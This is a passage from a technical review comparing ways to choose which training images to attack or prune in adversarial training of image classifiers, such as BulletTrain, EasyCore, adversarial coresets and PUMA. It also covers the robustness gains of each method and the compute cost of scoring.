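| Cat | 50 | 41 | 37.8 |

Attacking the classes that are hardest to classify helps the others most. Average robust accuracy on the other nine classes is 21 points higher when only cats are attacked than when only cars are. This is only partly because the other nine classes are easier when cats are excluded. When every class is attacked, the average without cats is just 5 points higher than the average without cars. Attacking only cats even makes trucks more robust (53%) than attacking only cars does (35%).

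Each class is also more robust when it is the only one attacked than when every class is attacked. The network probably learns to classify ambiguous perturbed images as the attacked class, because all the perturbed images in training come from that class. Part of the class's robustness is therefore probably a bias towards it.

Losch and colleagues also added 2,500 rodent pictures from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 as an eleventh class and attacked only those. Robust accuracy on the original ten classes reached 33.3%, although training included no adversarial examples from them. How well robustness transfers depends strongly on the perturbation budget. When only cats were attacked, robust accuracy on the other classes was 58% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 but 12% at a budget of 1.

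### How many samples need attacking

To choose individual images, they ranked the dataset by the entropy of the network's predicted probabilities $p_i$:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is high when the network spreads its probability over several classes. They averaged it over all epochs of a standard training run and called the images with the highest entropy the hardest. These are the CIFAR-10 results when the hardest images are attacked first:

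| Images attacked | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 91.9 | 52.1 |
| 10,000 | 91.2 | 59.1 |
| 15,000 | 90.5 | 63.3 |
| 25,000 | 89.4 | 66.3 |
| 40,000 | 89.4 | 68.7 |
| 50,000 (all) | 89.2 | 69.0 |

Attacking half the images gives 96% of the robust accuracy of full adversarial training, and also comes close on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. The attacked images should come from many classes, since attacking 5,000 cat images gives an overall robust accuracy of only 39.0%, compared with 52.1% for attacking the 5,000 hardest images.

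Leaving the easiest 10,000 images unattacked lowers robust accuracy by just 0.3 points. When Lee and colleagues removed the easiest 10,000, it fell by 2.1 points. This suggests that easy images help robustness mostly as clean data, but the two experiments used different networks, norms and rankings.

Even fewer images need to be attacked if the network's features will be reused on another dataset. Losch and colleagues froze the trained features and fitted a small new classifier to the new dataset. Attacking 30% of the original training images nearly matched full adversarial training, provided the attacked images had extra weight. When only 10 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes were attacked, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 8% if every image had equal weight and 30% if the attacked and unattacked images had equal total weight.

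### Why hard samples look better in these experiments

Attacking the hardest images first gave much higher robust accuracy than attacking the easiest first. This seems to contradict the removal experiments, in which adversarial training did as well or better without the hardest images.

But Losch and colleagues found that attacking randomly chosen images worked about as well as attacking the hardest ones on all three datasets. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against attacking only easy images than for attacking hard ones. They suggest that diversity matters more than closeness to the decision boundary. This is supported by Ge and colleagues' observation that the easy images within a class look very much alike, while the hard ones vary a lot.

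"Hard" also means different things in different studies:

| Study | What makes a sample hard | Training behind the score | Samples outside the chosen group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losch and colleagues | High entropy | Standard | Kept as clean images |
| Liu and colleagues | High average loss under attack | PGD | Removed |
| Dong and colleagues | Rarely classified correctly under attack | PGD | Removed |
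| Lee and colleagues | Mostly, frequent misclassification | Mostly the same PGD run | Removed |

Entropy ignores the label. For the three predictions used earlier to illustrate EL2N, where the label is the first class, the two scores disagree about which sample is hardest:

| Predicted probabilities | EL2N | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) | 0.79 | 0.94 |
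| (0.02, 0.95, 0.03) | 1.37 | 0.23 |

The third sample, which may be mislabelled, is the hardest by EL2N and the easiest by entropy. Entropy is high for samples near the boundary, whereas error counts and losses are also high for samples far on the wrong side of it.

This difference may not matter much in practice. When Losch and colleagues replaced entropy with a score that does use the label, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 21.0% to 22.3% with 5,000 images attacked, and from 38.0% to 38.1% with 25,000. Both scores came from standard training, though, and a standard network eventually fits almost every training image, so few images would stay misclassified for long.

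The network used to compute the score could matter more. Nieth and colleagues found that, for pruning, scores from an adversarially trained network on perturbed images preserved robustness better than scores from standard training. But a ranking that isn't specific to adversarial training doesn't always favour hard samples. Ramesh and colleagues, for example, use their AIGN ranking to keep the easy samples and delete the rest.

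The most important difference is probably what happens to the remaining samples. A network trained only on hard images under attack must learn the classes from those images alone. In the experiments of Losch and colleagues, the network also trains on tens of thousands of clean, mostly easier images, so it needs the attacked ones only for robustness.

Keeping the unattacked samples also puts easiest-first selection at a disadvantage, because the hard images stay in the training set as clean data. Ge and colleagues found that giving hard images more weight in the clean loss caused severe robust overfitting. If training on clean hard images reduces robustness, and attacking them only offsets this harm, then attacking them helps even though including them in the training set has almost no net effect. Both sets of results would then be correct. To test this, one could attack the easiest half of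 CIFAR-10 and compare keeping the hard half as clean images with deleting it, using the same network, ranking and budget.

The result also depends on the attack. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a CIFAR image to change by up to 1.74 in ℓ2 norm, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. When Losch and colleagues repeated the experiment with this ℓ∞ budget, robust accuracy dropped to 0% on both CIFAR datasets if they attacked only the hardest 10% of images, but not if they attacked the easiest 10% or a random 10%. Using more, smaller attack steps reduced the problem but didn't fully solve it. So at the budget used in most of the removal experiments, a small attacked set of only hard images fails here as well.

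### Choosing samples near the decision boundary

Several faster training methods decide which images to attack as training goes on. Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *BulletTrain*, divide each batch into three groups:

- **Outliers** are images that the network already misclassifies without an attack.
- **Boundary examples** are images that it classifies correctly until they are attacked.
- **Robust examples** are images that it classifies correctly even under attack.

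An experiment on MNIST's handwritten digits tested the value of attacking each group during training. The images were sorted into groups using a ten-step attack. The baseline, which attacked every image with seven steps, reached a robust accuracy of 90.6%. Robust accuracy stayed below 40% when the boundary examples were never attacked, but reached 89.2% without attacks on the robust examples. Without attacks on the outliers, it was one percentage point higher than the baseline. This gain may be luck, because it is the best result from many settings compared with a single baseline.

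Sorting images with a full attack would save no time, so BulletTrain estimates the groups from the network's predictions on the clean images. It scores each image by the variance of the predicted class probabilities, which is high when the network is confident, and makes the score negative if the prediction is wrong. Images with negative scores are outliers. Among the others, those with the highest scores count as robust, and the rest are boundary examples. BulletTrain sets the share of the batch that counts as robust using the network's recent robust accuracy, scaled down to be cautious.

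On CIFAR-10 with TRADES and a WideResNet-34-10, boundary examples get the full ten attack steps, robust examples get two or none, and outliers get none:

| Training | Share with ten steps | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 100% | 84.92 | 56.61 | 1 |
| BulletTrain, two steps for robust examples | 28% | 85.89 | 56.35 | 2.2 |
| BulletTrain, no steps for robust examples | 26% | 87.50 | 52.10 | 2.7 |

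The robust examples make up just over half of the images. Removing even the weak two-step attack on them lowers robust accuracy by 4 points, so they have some value as adversarial examples. With MART, the two-step version raised robust accuracy from 57.39% to 58.74% and trained 1.9 times as fast. All of these results rely only on PGD. For TRADES, Hua and colleagues also ran PGD with up to 1,000 steps and found almost no difference from the original method, but running more steps doesn't rule out gradient masking.

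BulletTrain doesn't attack the hardest images, the outliers. Its boundary examples are closer to what Losch and colleagues call hard, since the network is unsure about both. The groups change as the network learns, so an image that isn't attacked in one epoch may be attacked in the next. A figure of "28% attacked" therefore doesn't mean that the other 72% never need it.

Li and Spratling (2025) give another reason to use less computation on safe images. Many of the least vulnerable training images remain correctly classified even at about 30 times the perturbation budget, so the network probably learns little from attacks on them at the normal budget. On the other hand, a method that concentrates its attacks near the boundary may select many ambiguous images. In *Improving Adversarial Resilience and Efficiency in Computer Vision Models*, Chen (2025) shares the view of Dong, Xu and colleagues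 that labelling such images with a single class causes problems.

Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, choose images by their margin $m$, the difference between the score of the correct class and the highest score of any other class. They attack a quarter of each batch, drawn at random with probabilities proportional to

$$\frac{1}{|m| + c}$$

where $c$ is a small constant. Because of the absolute value, both very safe and badly misclassified images have a low chance of selection. A second rule favours images whose gradients point in the same direction as the average gradient of the batch.

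With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the margin rule reached 40.25% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD, compared with 38.02% for attacking every image, 32.19% for the gradient rule and 30.23% for random selection. The results are for PGD only, although the paper also lists AutoAttack among its tests. Training time fell 22%, from 256 to 199 minutes. The paper calls this nearly a twofold reduction, and we would expect a threefold one from simply counting passes.

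The advantage over random selection did not hold up in a later test. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, ran the margin rule on three datasets with a PreAct ResNet-18. Robust accuracy is under 50-step PGD, with 20% of each batch attacked:

| Selection | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
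| All images attacked | 36.09 | 14.21 | 8.81 |
| Random | 31.95 | 10.22 | 8.79 |
| Margin | 31.92 | 12.83 | 5.85 |
| Augmentation stability | 38.49 | 18.27 | 12.90 |

The margin rule matches random selection on CIFAR-10, beats it on CIFAR-100 and does worse on Tiny-ImageNet. It took 100 minutes on CIFAR-10, while attacking every image took 19. Margins are quick to compute, so this slowdown probably comes from the implementation.

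The last row is the method Asante and colleagues propose. It makes an altered copy of each image, for example by flipping or cropping it, and divides the change in the network's outputs by the change in the pixels. It then attacks the images with the highest ratios. Their proof that this ratio can't exceed the network's true local sensitivity holds only if the altered copy lies within the small neighbourhood being considered. Flipping a photograph usually changes it far more than an attack of 8/255 could.

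Their method beats full adversarial training on all three datasets, but the baselines are weak. On CIFAR-10, full PGD training reaches only 36% robust accuracy, while similar networks in other work exceed 50% under PGD, and standard training reaches only 83% standard accuracy. Short training is a likely cause, and the method's advantage could shrink or disappear with longer training. The method saves 14% of the training time on CIFAR-10 and 56% on CIFAR-100. The saving is larger on CIFAR-100 only because full adversarial training took twice as long on that dataset, even though both datasets have the same number and size of images.

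*Vulnerable Data-Aware Adversarial Training* applies a margin-based filter to fast adversarial training and reports up to 76% better efficiency than other fast methods, with gains in both standard and adversarial accuracy. Its experiments include the full ImageNet-1K dataset. Another option is to run a trial attack that takes little compute on every image, then use PGD only on the images where the trial attack fools the model.

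The results for BulletTrain, the margin rule and the augmentation rule all need checking with AutoAttack, because GAIRAT, which also concentrates on images near the boundary, lost its lead under that attack. The three methods may avoid this problem because, unlike GAIRAT, they keep safe images at full weight as clean data.

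## Pruning and coreset methods compared with random selection

Removing the hardest fifth of CIFAR-10 before adversarial training reduces robustness little or not at all, while removing a random fifth reduces it by several points. Someone who knew which samples matter for robustness might therefore need much less training data. But a selection method is useful only if it produces a more robust model than a random subset of the same size and still saves computation after scoring the samples is included. Many published comparisons omit one of these checks.

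### Standard and adversarial scores on CIFAR-10

Nieth and colleagues pruned CIFAR-10 by dynamic uncertainty, discarding the images on which the network's confidence fluctuated least. They tried all three versions of the score, then trained a new WideResNet-28-10 with TRADES on the remaining images. The table gives its robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Images chosen by | ℓ∞, 25% pruned | ℓ∞, 50% pruned | ℓ2, 25% pruned | ℓ2, 50% pruned |
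|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 50.22 | 39.47 | 71.50 | 62.93 |
| Adversarial training, clean images | 50.10 | 33.86 | 72.41 | 63.07 |
| Adversarial training, perturbed images | 52.58 | 41.04 | 72.81 | 66.93 |
| Random choice | 47.58 | 44.93 | 67.20 | 64.21 |
| *No pruning* | *54.19* | *54.19* | *72.97* | *72.97* |

Scores from perturbed images gave a more robust model than standard scores in every comparison, by 1.3 to 4.0 points. With half the data pruned under the ℓ2 attack, scores from perturbed images did better than random selection, while standard scores did worse. The robust network alone doesn't explain the advantage, since under ℓ∞, scoring clean images on that network was no better than using standard scores with 25% of the data pruned and 5.6 points worse with 50% pruned.

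When half the data was pruned under ℓ∞, random selection gave the highest robust accuracy, by almost 4 points. The uncertainty scores probably did worse because pruning the least uncertain images removes most of the easy ones, which adversarial training needs. Standard accuracy fits this explanation, since training on the uncertain half of CIFAR-10, chosen with scores from perturbed images, raised it to 80.19% from 77.38% with random selection, even though robustness was lower.

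The random baseline may be too low when 25% of the data is pruned. Under ℓ∞, randomly pruning the first quarter lowered accuracy by 6.6 points and pruning the second lowered it by only 2.7 more, although we would expect each further cut to do more damage. The random run at 25% was also reported to be 2.83 times as fast as training on all the data, but it should be only 1.33 times as fast with the same number of epochs. If it trained for fewer epochs, the reported gains over random pruning at 25% are overstated.

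### Keeping the easy samples

EasyCore, a method developed by Ramesh and colleagues, keeps the easy images. It trains one network in the standard way, ranks the images by AIGN (the average size of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels), and keeps those with the lowest values. On ImageNet it also keeps the same number of images from each class.

They compared EasyCore with uniform random selection under both standard training and TRADES. Each cell gives the result for EasyCore first and for uniform selection second. Robust accuracy is under 20-step PGD:

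| Dataset and share kept | Standard training, standard accuracy | TRADES, standard accuracy | TRADES, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 77.40 / 84.56 | 68.05 / 66.94 | 38.71 / 36.27 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 89.57 / 93.30 | 79.45 / 78.07 | 48.01 / 46.27 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 53.12 / 55.06 | 39.12 / 34.72 | 19.90 / 14.05 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 72.01 / 73.76 | 50.25 / 47.54 | 25.53 / 22.40 |
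| ImageNet-100, 20% | – | 53.94 / 52.30 | 43.66 / 41.78 |
| ImageNet-100, 40% | – | 64.06 / 63.12 | 51.66 / 52.76 |

On both CIFAR datasets, training on the easy images worked worse than training on a random subset in standard training, but better in adversarial training. With TRADES, the easy images also gave higher standard accuracy than the random subset. Hard images are apparently so difficult to learn in adversarial training that leaving them out improves accuracy on clean images too, at least with this little data.

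On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, EasyCore's robustness advantage over uniform selection shrank from 3.2 points when 5% of the images were kept to 1.9 points at 20%, and at 40% EasyCore was 1.1 points worse. ImageNet-100 has about 128,000 training images, so 40% is about 51,000. When Lee and colleagues trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, keeping the easy ones was still better for robustness than keeping the hard ones. The two results are consistent with hard images becoming the better choice somewhere above 40,000 images, but the ImageNet-100 tests used a perturbation budget of 4/255, and smaller budgets also favour hard images.

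EasyCore weakens the case that pruning for robustness needs scores from adversarial training. It ranks images using a network trained in the standard way, yet still picks better training sets than random selection does. Nieth and colleagues found a gap between standard and adversarial scores, but it may be partly specific to dynamic uncertainty, a score that barely separates most images in standard training.

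EasyCore's results don't show that standard scores work as well as adversarial ones, because Ramesh and colleagues don't report a version that selects by gradients from an adversarially trained network. When Lee and colleagues compared the two kinds of scores for label softening, standard scores gave about half the gain of adversarial ones. EasyCore also balances the classes only on ImageNet, so some of its gain on CIFAR could come from a change in the mix of classes.

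Testing with PGD probably doesn't exaggerate EasyCore's advantage over uniform selection, which might be larger under AutoAttack. When Dong et al. and Lee et al. removed hard images, the benefit was smaller under PGD than under stronger attacks.

The paper also reports that EasyCore improves robustness under standard training by up to 7 points. On CIFAR-100 with 60% of the images kept, robust accuracy was 31.88% with EasyCore and 24.45% with uniform selection. But these tests used a perturbation budget of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual 8/255. Networks with standard training have almost no robustness at the usual budget, whatever data they train on, so the result doesn't mean that choosing easy images can replace adversarial training.

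Some of the other baselines in those tests may be too weak. They come from DeepCore, a public library of selection methods. Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, fixed nine errors in DeepCore's code, including one that caused sample-weighting methods to ignore their weights. That error doesn't affect the comparison with uniform selection.

### Pruning by loss early in training

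Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Data Pruning*, avoided a separate scoring run. They started adversarial training on the full dataset, measured each image's loss after a few epochs, and then discarded part of the data for the rest of the run. Their main loss-based rule discards equal numbers of images from the two ends of the ranking, those with the lowest and the highest loss. They used one-step FGSM training and averaged AutoAttack accuracy over 30 networks:

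| Share discarded | CIFAR-10, by loss | CIFAR-10, at random | MNIST, by loss | MNIST, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37.84 | 39.63 | 67.43 | 60.77 |
| 60% | 25.32 | 33.54 | 70.11 | 65.50 |
| *None* | *44.59* | *44.59* | *70.05* | *70.05* |

On CIFAR-10, pruning by loss was worse than random pruning, by 8 points at the higher pruning rate. It was better on MNIST, where discarding 60% of the images by loss did not reduce robustness. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the digit classes are dense and well separated, so many images are redundant. However, the standard deviation across individual MNIST networks was 7 to 11 points in most of these settings, so a difference of two or three points between averages is weak evidence that one method is better.

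The random-selection results on CIFAR-10 follow the same odd pattern as those of Nieth and colleagues. Discarding the first 20% of the data lowered the score by 5.0 points, and discarding another 40% lowered it by only 6.1 more. The steep early drop may therefore be real rather than a fault in one paper's baseline.

Kaufmann and colleagues also pruned CIFAR-10 by discarding only low-loss or only high-loss images. Discarding low-loss images badly damaged both standard and robust accuracy. Discarding high-loss images mainly hurt standard accuracy, but it also left robust accuracy slightly below the random baseline. This last result is the opposite of what EasyCore and the removal experiments of Dong and colleagues would suggest.

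The one-step attack could explain this, since Liu and colleagues found that FGSM training works much better on hard images than PGD training does. The score is also noisier because it uses the loss at one early point in training instead of an average over the whole run. Pruning later is unlikely to have helped much by itself, since Kaufmann and colleagues discarded random images at different epochs and found that waiting longer made no significant difference.

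### Adversarial coresets

A coreset method tries to find a small, weighted set of samples that can stand in for the full dataset. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022), in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, adapted two such methods to adversarial training. They look for a subset $S$ and weights $\gamma_j$ whose combined gradient is close to that of the full dataset $D$:

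$$\min_{S,\gamma}\;\Big\lVert \sum_{i\in D}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x_i',y_i)-\sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x_j',y_j)\Big\rVert$$

where $x_i'$ is the perturbed version of image $i$. Their reason is a bound on how well gradient descent does when it uses only the subset. If the loss is convex, then after $T$ steps

$$\min_t L(\theta_t)-L(\theta^*)\;\le\;\frac{\Delta\sigma}{\sqrt T}+\frac{\Delta}{T}\sum_{t}\Gamma_t$$

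Here $L(\theta)$ is the adversarial loss over the full dataset, $\theta^*$ denotes the best weights, $\Delta$ is an upper bound on the weights' distance from $\theta^*$, and $\sigma$ is an upper bound on the size of the gradients. The mismatch $\Gamma_t$ is the norm in the first formula at step $t$. Longer training shrinks the first term of the bound but not the second, which stays large unless the subset approximates the full dataset well.

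The bound only motivates the method, because neural networks aren't convex, and it concerns the training loss. A subset that perfectly imitated the full dataset would also reproduce the robust overfitting that occurs in full training. The method is therefore a way to get the same model with less computation, rather than a way to find the samples that matter most for robustness.

Training has four steps:

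1. Train on the full dataset for a short warm-up period.
2. Attack every training image and compute its gradient in the last layer of the network, which is much cheaper than the full gradient.
3. Choose the subset and its weights with a greedy algorithm. One option, Craig, picks images that represent many others with similar gradients. The other, GradMatch, keeps adding whatever best reduces the remaining mismatch.
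4. Train on the subset alone, and choose a new one every so many epochs.

To save time, the greedy algorithm chooses whole batches instead of single images. The results below are for GradMatch with half of CIFAR-10. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested robust accuracy with an attack like the one they used in training:

| Network and training | Full dataset, robust accuracy | Full dataset, minutes | Coreset, robust accuracy | Coreset, minutes |
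|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 44.19 | 344 | 41.52 | 179 |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 41.39 | 293 | 45.23 | 148 |
| WideResNet-28-10, TRADES | 45.08 | 2,060 | 47.83 | 1,032 |
| WideResNet-28-10, PGD | 45.49 | 2,713 | 42.16 | 1,364 |
| WideResNet-28-10, PGD, half the epochs | 48.86 | 1,024 | 48.98 | 523 |

The coreset roughly halves the training time. Its effect on robustness ranges from a gain of 3.8 points to a loss of 3.3, with no clear pattern by network or training method. Standard accuracy falls by 2 to 3 points in every case.

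The last two rows show the effect of shorter training. Halving the epochs on the full dataset raised robust accuracy from 45.49% to 48.86%, probably by avoiding some robust overfitting. That run was quicker and more robust than the full-length coreset run. (Halving the epochs should only have halved the time, so some of the saving probably comes from differences between machines.) At half length, the coreset matched the full dataset in about half the time. The paper doesn't compare that coreset run with training on the full dataset for a quarter of the epochs, which would take about as long.

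Dolatabadi and colleagues found that, with TRADES, GradMatch produced more robust models than random selection at every subset size they tried, though they show this only as a curve, without numbers. Ramesh and colleagues got results less favourable to coresets. They ran the Craig version without a warm-up, choosing a new subset every 20 epochs, on the same datasets and network as their uniform baseline. With 20% of CIFAR-10, Craig reached 40.26% robust accuracy, 4 points above uniform selection, but with 60% the two were about level. On CIFAR-100, Craig was 1.4 points below uniform selection at 20% and 4.9 below at 60%.

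Choosing a new subset every 20 epochs may account for much of Craig's gain at 20% of CIFAR-10. Over 100 epochs, Craig's five subsets can cover a large part of the dataset, while the uniform baseline trains on the same 20% throughout. When Ramesh and colleagues chose the Craig subset only once, Craig scored 36.05%, just below uniform selection at 36.27%. A fairer random baseline would also draw a new subset every 20 epochs.

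Dolatabadi and colleagues also tried keeping the images outside the coreset as clean training data. With PGD training and a ResNet-18, this raised standard accuracy from 80.67% to 84.31% but lowered robust accuracy from 45.23% to 40.05%. The lower figure is still 97% of the robust accuracy from full adversarial training, similar to the 96% that Losch and colleagues reached by attacking half of CIFAR-10 and keeping the rest clean. In this coreset experiment, however, removing the other half of the images gave higher robust accuracy than either keeping them clean or attacking the full dataset.

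Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, tested two coreset methods under AutoAttack. One matches gradients in the same way as GradMatch. The other, based on a method called GLISTER, chooses the training images that lead to the lowest adversarial loss on a separate validation set. They used TRADES and a ResNet-18, chose a new subset every 20 epochs, and compared pruning with BulletTrain, which keeps every image but attacks most of them weakly or not at all:

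| Method | CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | CIFAR-10, speed-up | CIFAR-100, robust accuracy | CIFAR-100, speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TRADES | 49.06 | 1 | 23.39 | 1 |
| GLISTER version | 41.61 | 3.4 | 20.57 | 1.9 |
| GradMatch version | 42.19 | 3.0 | 20.42 | 1.9 |
| BulletTrain | 47.93 | 2.2 | 23.85 | 2.2 |

The coresets keep 30% of CIFAR-10 and 50% of CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, BulletTrain was both faster and more robust than training on half the data. On CIFAR-10, it lost about 1 point with a 2.2-fold speed-up, while the coresets lost about 7 points with a speed-up of at least threefold. Reducing the computation used for attacks therefore seems to be a better trade-off than training on fewer images, at least for moderate speed-ups.

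These numbers also show how BulletTrain performs under AutoAttack, whereas its original results relied on PGD. It performed well with TRADES but lost 3.2 points with MART on CIFAR-10, where the original PGD results had shown a gain.

Li and colleagues criticize Kaufmann and colleagues' loss-based pruning rule because random pruning did better. But Li and colleagues don't include a random baseline in their own experiments, so their results can't show whether their choice of images helped.

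### Large synthetic training sets

The most robust CIFAR-10 models now train on the original 50,000 images plus millions from generative models. That much data largely eliminates robust overfitting, which was one of the main reasons for removing hard images.

Scoring millions of images by training on all of them would defeat the purpose of pruning. Nieth and colleagues therefore scored a small part of the data and estimated the rest. They began with 2 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. Their procedure was:

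1. Run adversarial training on 100,000 other synthetic images, and separately on the original CIFAR-10 images, to get their uncertainty scores.
2. Pass every image through an existing vision network that turns it into a vector, so that similar images have nearby vectors.
3. Give each unscored image the average score of its nearest scored neighbours.
4. Discard the million images with the lowest estimated scores.

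Under ℓ∞, the resulting model had a robust accuracy of 62.29%, compared with 63.13% for a model trained on a million randomly chosen images. Pruning within each class, so that every class kept the same number of images, raised robust accuracy to 63.56%, 0.43 points above random selection. Under ℓ2, the class-balanced version beat random selection by 0.49 points.

Gains this small could be noise. An earlier model, trained the same way on a million synthetic images not selected by score, reached 63.35% under ℓ∞ and 79.98% under ℓ2. The model trained on Nieth and colleagues' million random images reached 63.13% and 80.79%. The results for these two unselected sets differ by 0.22 and 0.81 points, about as much as the results for the selected and random sets.

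A smaller experiment shows where the estimates fail. Nieth and colleagues took 50,000 new synthetic images, scored them both directly and from their neighbours, and pruned them under ℓ∞:

| Images chosen by | 25% pruned | 50% pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Direct adversarial scores | 52.26 | 48.52 |
| Scores estimated from neighbours | 50.39 | 42.11 |
| Random choice | 47.95 | 45.37 |

At 50% pruning, the estimated scores did worse than random selection, and standard accuracy fell to 67.10%, compared with 78.19% for random selection. Averaging over neighbours pulls every estimate towards the middle, which shrinks the differences between samples that pruning depends on. Direct scores beat random selection by 3 points at 50%, but on the original CIFAR-10 images they were almost 4 points worse. Adversarial scores therefore do not always fail at heavy pruning, and the result can differ even with the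 same attack and number of images.

Maroto and Frossard (2024), in *PUMA*, tested whether removing hard images still helps when synthetic data is added. They added a million generated images to CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES. For about the first 100 to 150 epochs, removing hard images gave more robust networks than removing the same number at random. After that, it gave less robust networks than random removal, and the gap grew with the number of hard images removed. By the end of training, removing easy images also gave better results than removing hard ones.

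The final accuracies below are for particular cuts, with robust accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, another gradient-based method. The cuts differ in size, so the rows for hard and easy images aren't directly comparable:

| Images removed | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.87 | 58.57 |
| Random 22% | 87.64 | 58.27 |
| Hardest 12% | 86.05 | 58.40 |
| Easiest 22% | 88.87 | 57.40 |
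| Hardest 12% and easiest 22% | 87.13 | 58.39 |

Removing a random fifth of the data here causes a drop of only 0.3 points, compared with 5 points when Kaufmann and colleagues did the same with the original CIFAR-10. With a million images, most samples have close substitutes, so a clever selection method can gain little over random selection. Hard and easy images still have different effects, though. Removing the hardest mainly lowers standard accuracy, while removing the easiest raises it and lowers robustness.

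Maroto and Frossard explain the change by adding an adversary to the perceptron model of Sorscher and colleagues. With plentiful data and no attack, removing easy samples, those far from the boundary, makes the error fall much faster as the dataset grows. A large enough attack eliminates this advantage because it can push samples near the true boundary to the other side, where their original labels are wrong. Removing easy samples leaves a larger share of these mislabelled ones. When Maroto and Frossard also removed every sample within the attack's reach of the boundary, the error again fell quickly. In this model, the best samples to keep are the hardest ones whose labels stay correct under attack.

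The rule didn't carry over directly to images. Removing both ends of the ranking worked about as well as removing a random 22%, possibly because nobody knows where the true boundary between photographs of cats and dogs lies. The PUMA method therefore keeps the hard images and weakens the attack on them. It estimates each image's distance from the boundary of an existing robust network, removes the farthest images, and limits the attack on the others so that it shouldn't cross the boundary. If the network already misclassifies an image, PUMA perturbs it to lower the loss instead.

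PUMA reached 90.65% standard and 58.42% robust accuracy with about a fifth of the images removed. Its standard accuracy was 3 points higher than when a similar number of images were pruned at random, and its robust accuracy was about the same. Most of the gain comes from the weaker attacks, since PUMA already reached 89.91% standard and 58.18% robust accuracy without any pruning.

Pruning did much worse on a harder dataset with 100 classes from ImageNet-21K. Robust accuracy was 14.56% with TRADES, 13.05% with PUMA without pruning, and 7.22% with PUMA after removing just 10% of the images. Over 80% of the images lay closer to the estimated boundary than the attack budget of 8/255, so PUMA was already weakening most of the attacks. Pruning the images farthest from the boundary removed many of the few that PUMA still attacked at full strength.

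### The cost of scoring

If scores come from a full adversarial run, pruning can't save computing on a single model, because the scoring run already costs as much as training on everything. Scores from standard training cost only about an eleventh as much when the attack is ten-step PGD. For scoring and training runs of the same length, the total cost relative to one full adversarial run is then

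$$\text{cost} = f + c, \qquad c \approx \begin{cases} 1/11 & \text{scores from a standard run}\\ 1 & \text{scores from an adversarial run}\end{cases}$$

where $f$ is the share of images kept. Keeping 75% costs about 0.84 with standard scores and 1.75 with adversarial scores. EasyCore needs roughly one more pass per image and epoch to compute the pixel gradients, so its $c$ is closer to 2/11.

Reusing the scores over $N$ training runs lowers the average compute per run to $f + c/N$. With 75% of the data kept, adversarial scores save compute only from the fifth run, while standard scores save it from the first. Standard scores may therefore be the better choice in practice, even if adversarial scores select better data.

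Estimating scores from a small part of the data is another way to reduce $c$. Schmidt, Dhungel and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation*, developed this idea further and tested it on larger datasets, mostly scoring a random 20% of the images. In standard training on ImageNet and on Places365, a dataset of scenes, pruning with full scores took longer than training on all the data. Pruning with estimated scores saved time from the first run but slightly reduced accuracy. Dynamic uncertainty again did worse than random choice when they pruned more than half the data, even without an attack.

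Pruning a synthetic dataset may not save training time. Nieth and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps regardless of dataset size, and Maroto and Frossard drew 50,000 images per epoch from the whole pool. In both setups, a smaller pool makes each image repeat more often without shortening training.

Liu and Han measured the total computation used by 11 selection methods in standard training, including the time spent on scoring. For each of 16 computing limits on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, they let every method use the best subset size and number of epochs that fit within the limit. One of three simple strategies performed best every time: class-balanced random selection, a new random subset each epoch, or training on the full dataset for fewer epochs.

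Scoring takes a lot of compute because nearly all methods must process the whole dataset before discarding anything. Liu and Han found that over 95% of one method's selection compute stayed the same however few images it kept. When 5% of ImageNet was kept, selection took 62% to 77% of the total time. In all 54 comparisons at equal subset sizes, the selected subset required more compute than a random one, and in 34 of them it also gave lower accuracy.

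Their results include the full ImageNet-1K dataset, but only for standard training. Scoring by a standard run is relatively cheaper in adversarial training, so selection might do better there. The next table puts the adversarial experiments side by side. The gain is in points of robust accuracy over a random subset of the same size, and the cost is relative to one adversarial run on all the data. The costs for CIFAR-10 pruning by Nieth and colleagues and for EasyCore are estimates from the formula, and the other numerical costs come from measured times:

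| Study | Source of scores | Share kept | Attack | Gain over random | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nieth and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Standard run | 75% | AutoAttack | +2.64 | 0.8 |
| Same | Standard run | 50% | AutoAttack | −5.46 | 0.6 |
| Same | Adversarial run | 75% | AutoAttack | +5.00 | 1.8 |
| Same | Adversarial run | 50% | AutoAttack | −3.89 | 1.5 |
| Same, synthetic images, ℓ∞ | Estimated from neighbours | 50% | AutoAttack | +0.43 | Full run plus scoring |
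| Ramesh and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Standard run | 60% | 20-step PGD | +1.74 | 0.8 |
| Same, ImageNet-100 | Standard run | 40% | 20-step PGD | −1.10 | 0.6 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Loss early in the same run | 80% | AutoAttack | −1.79 | 0.9 |
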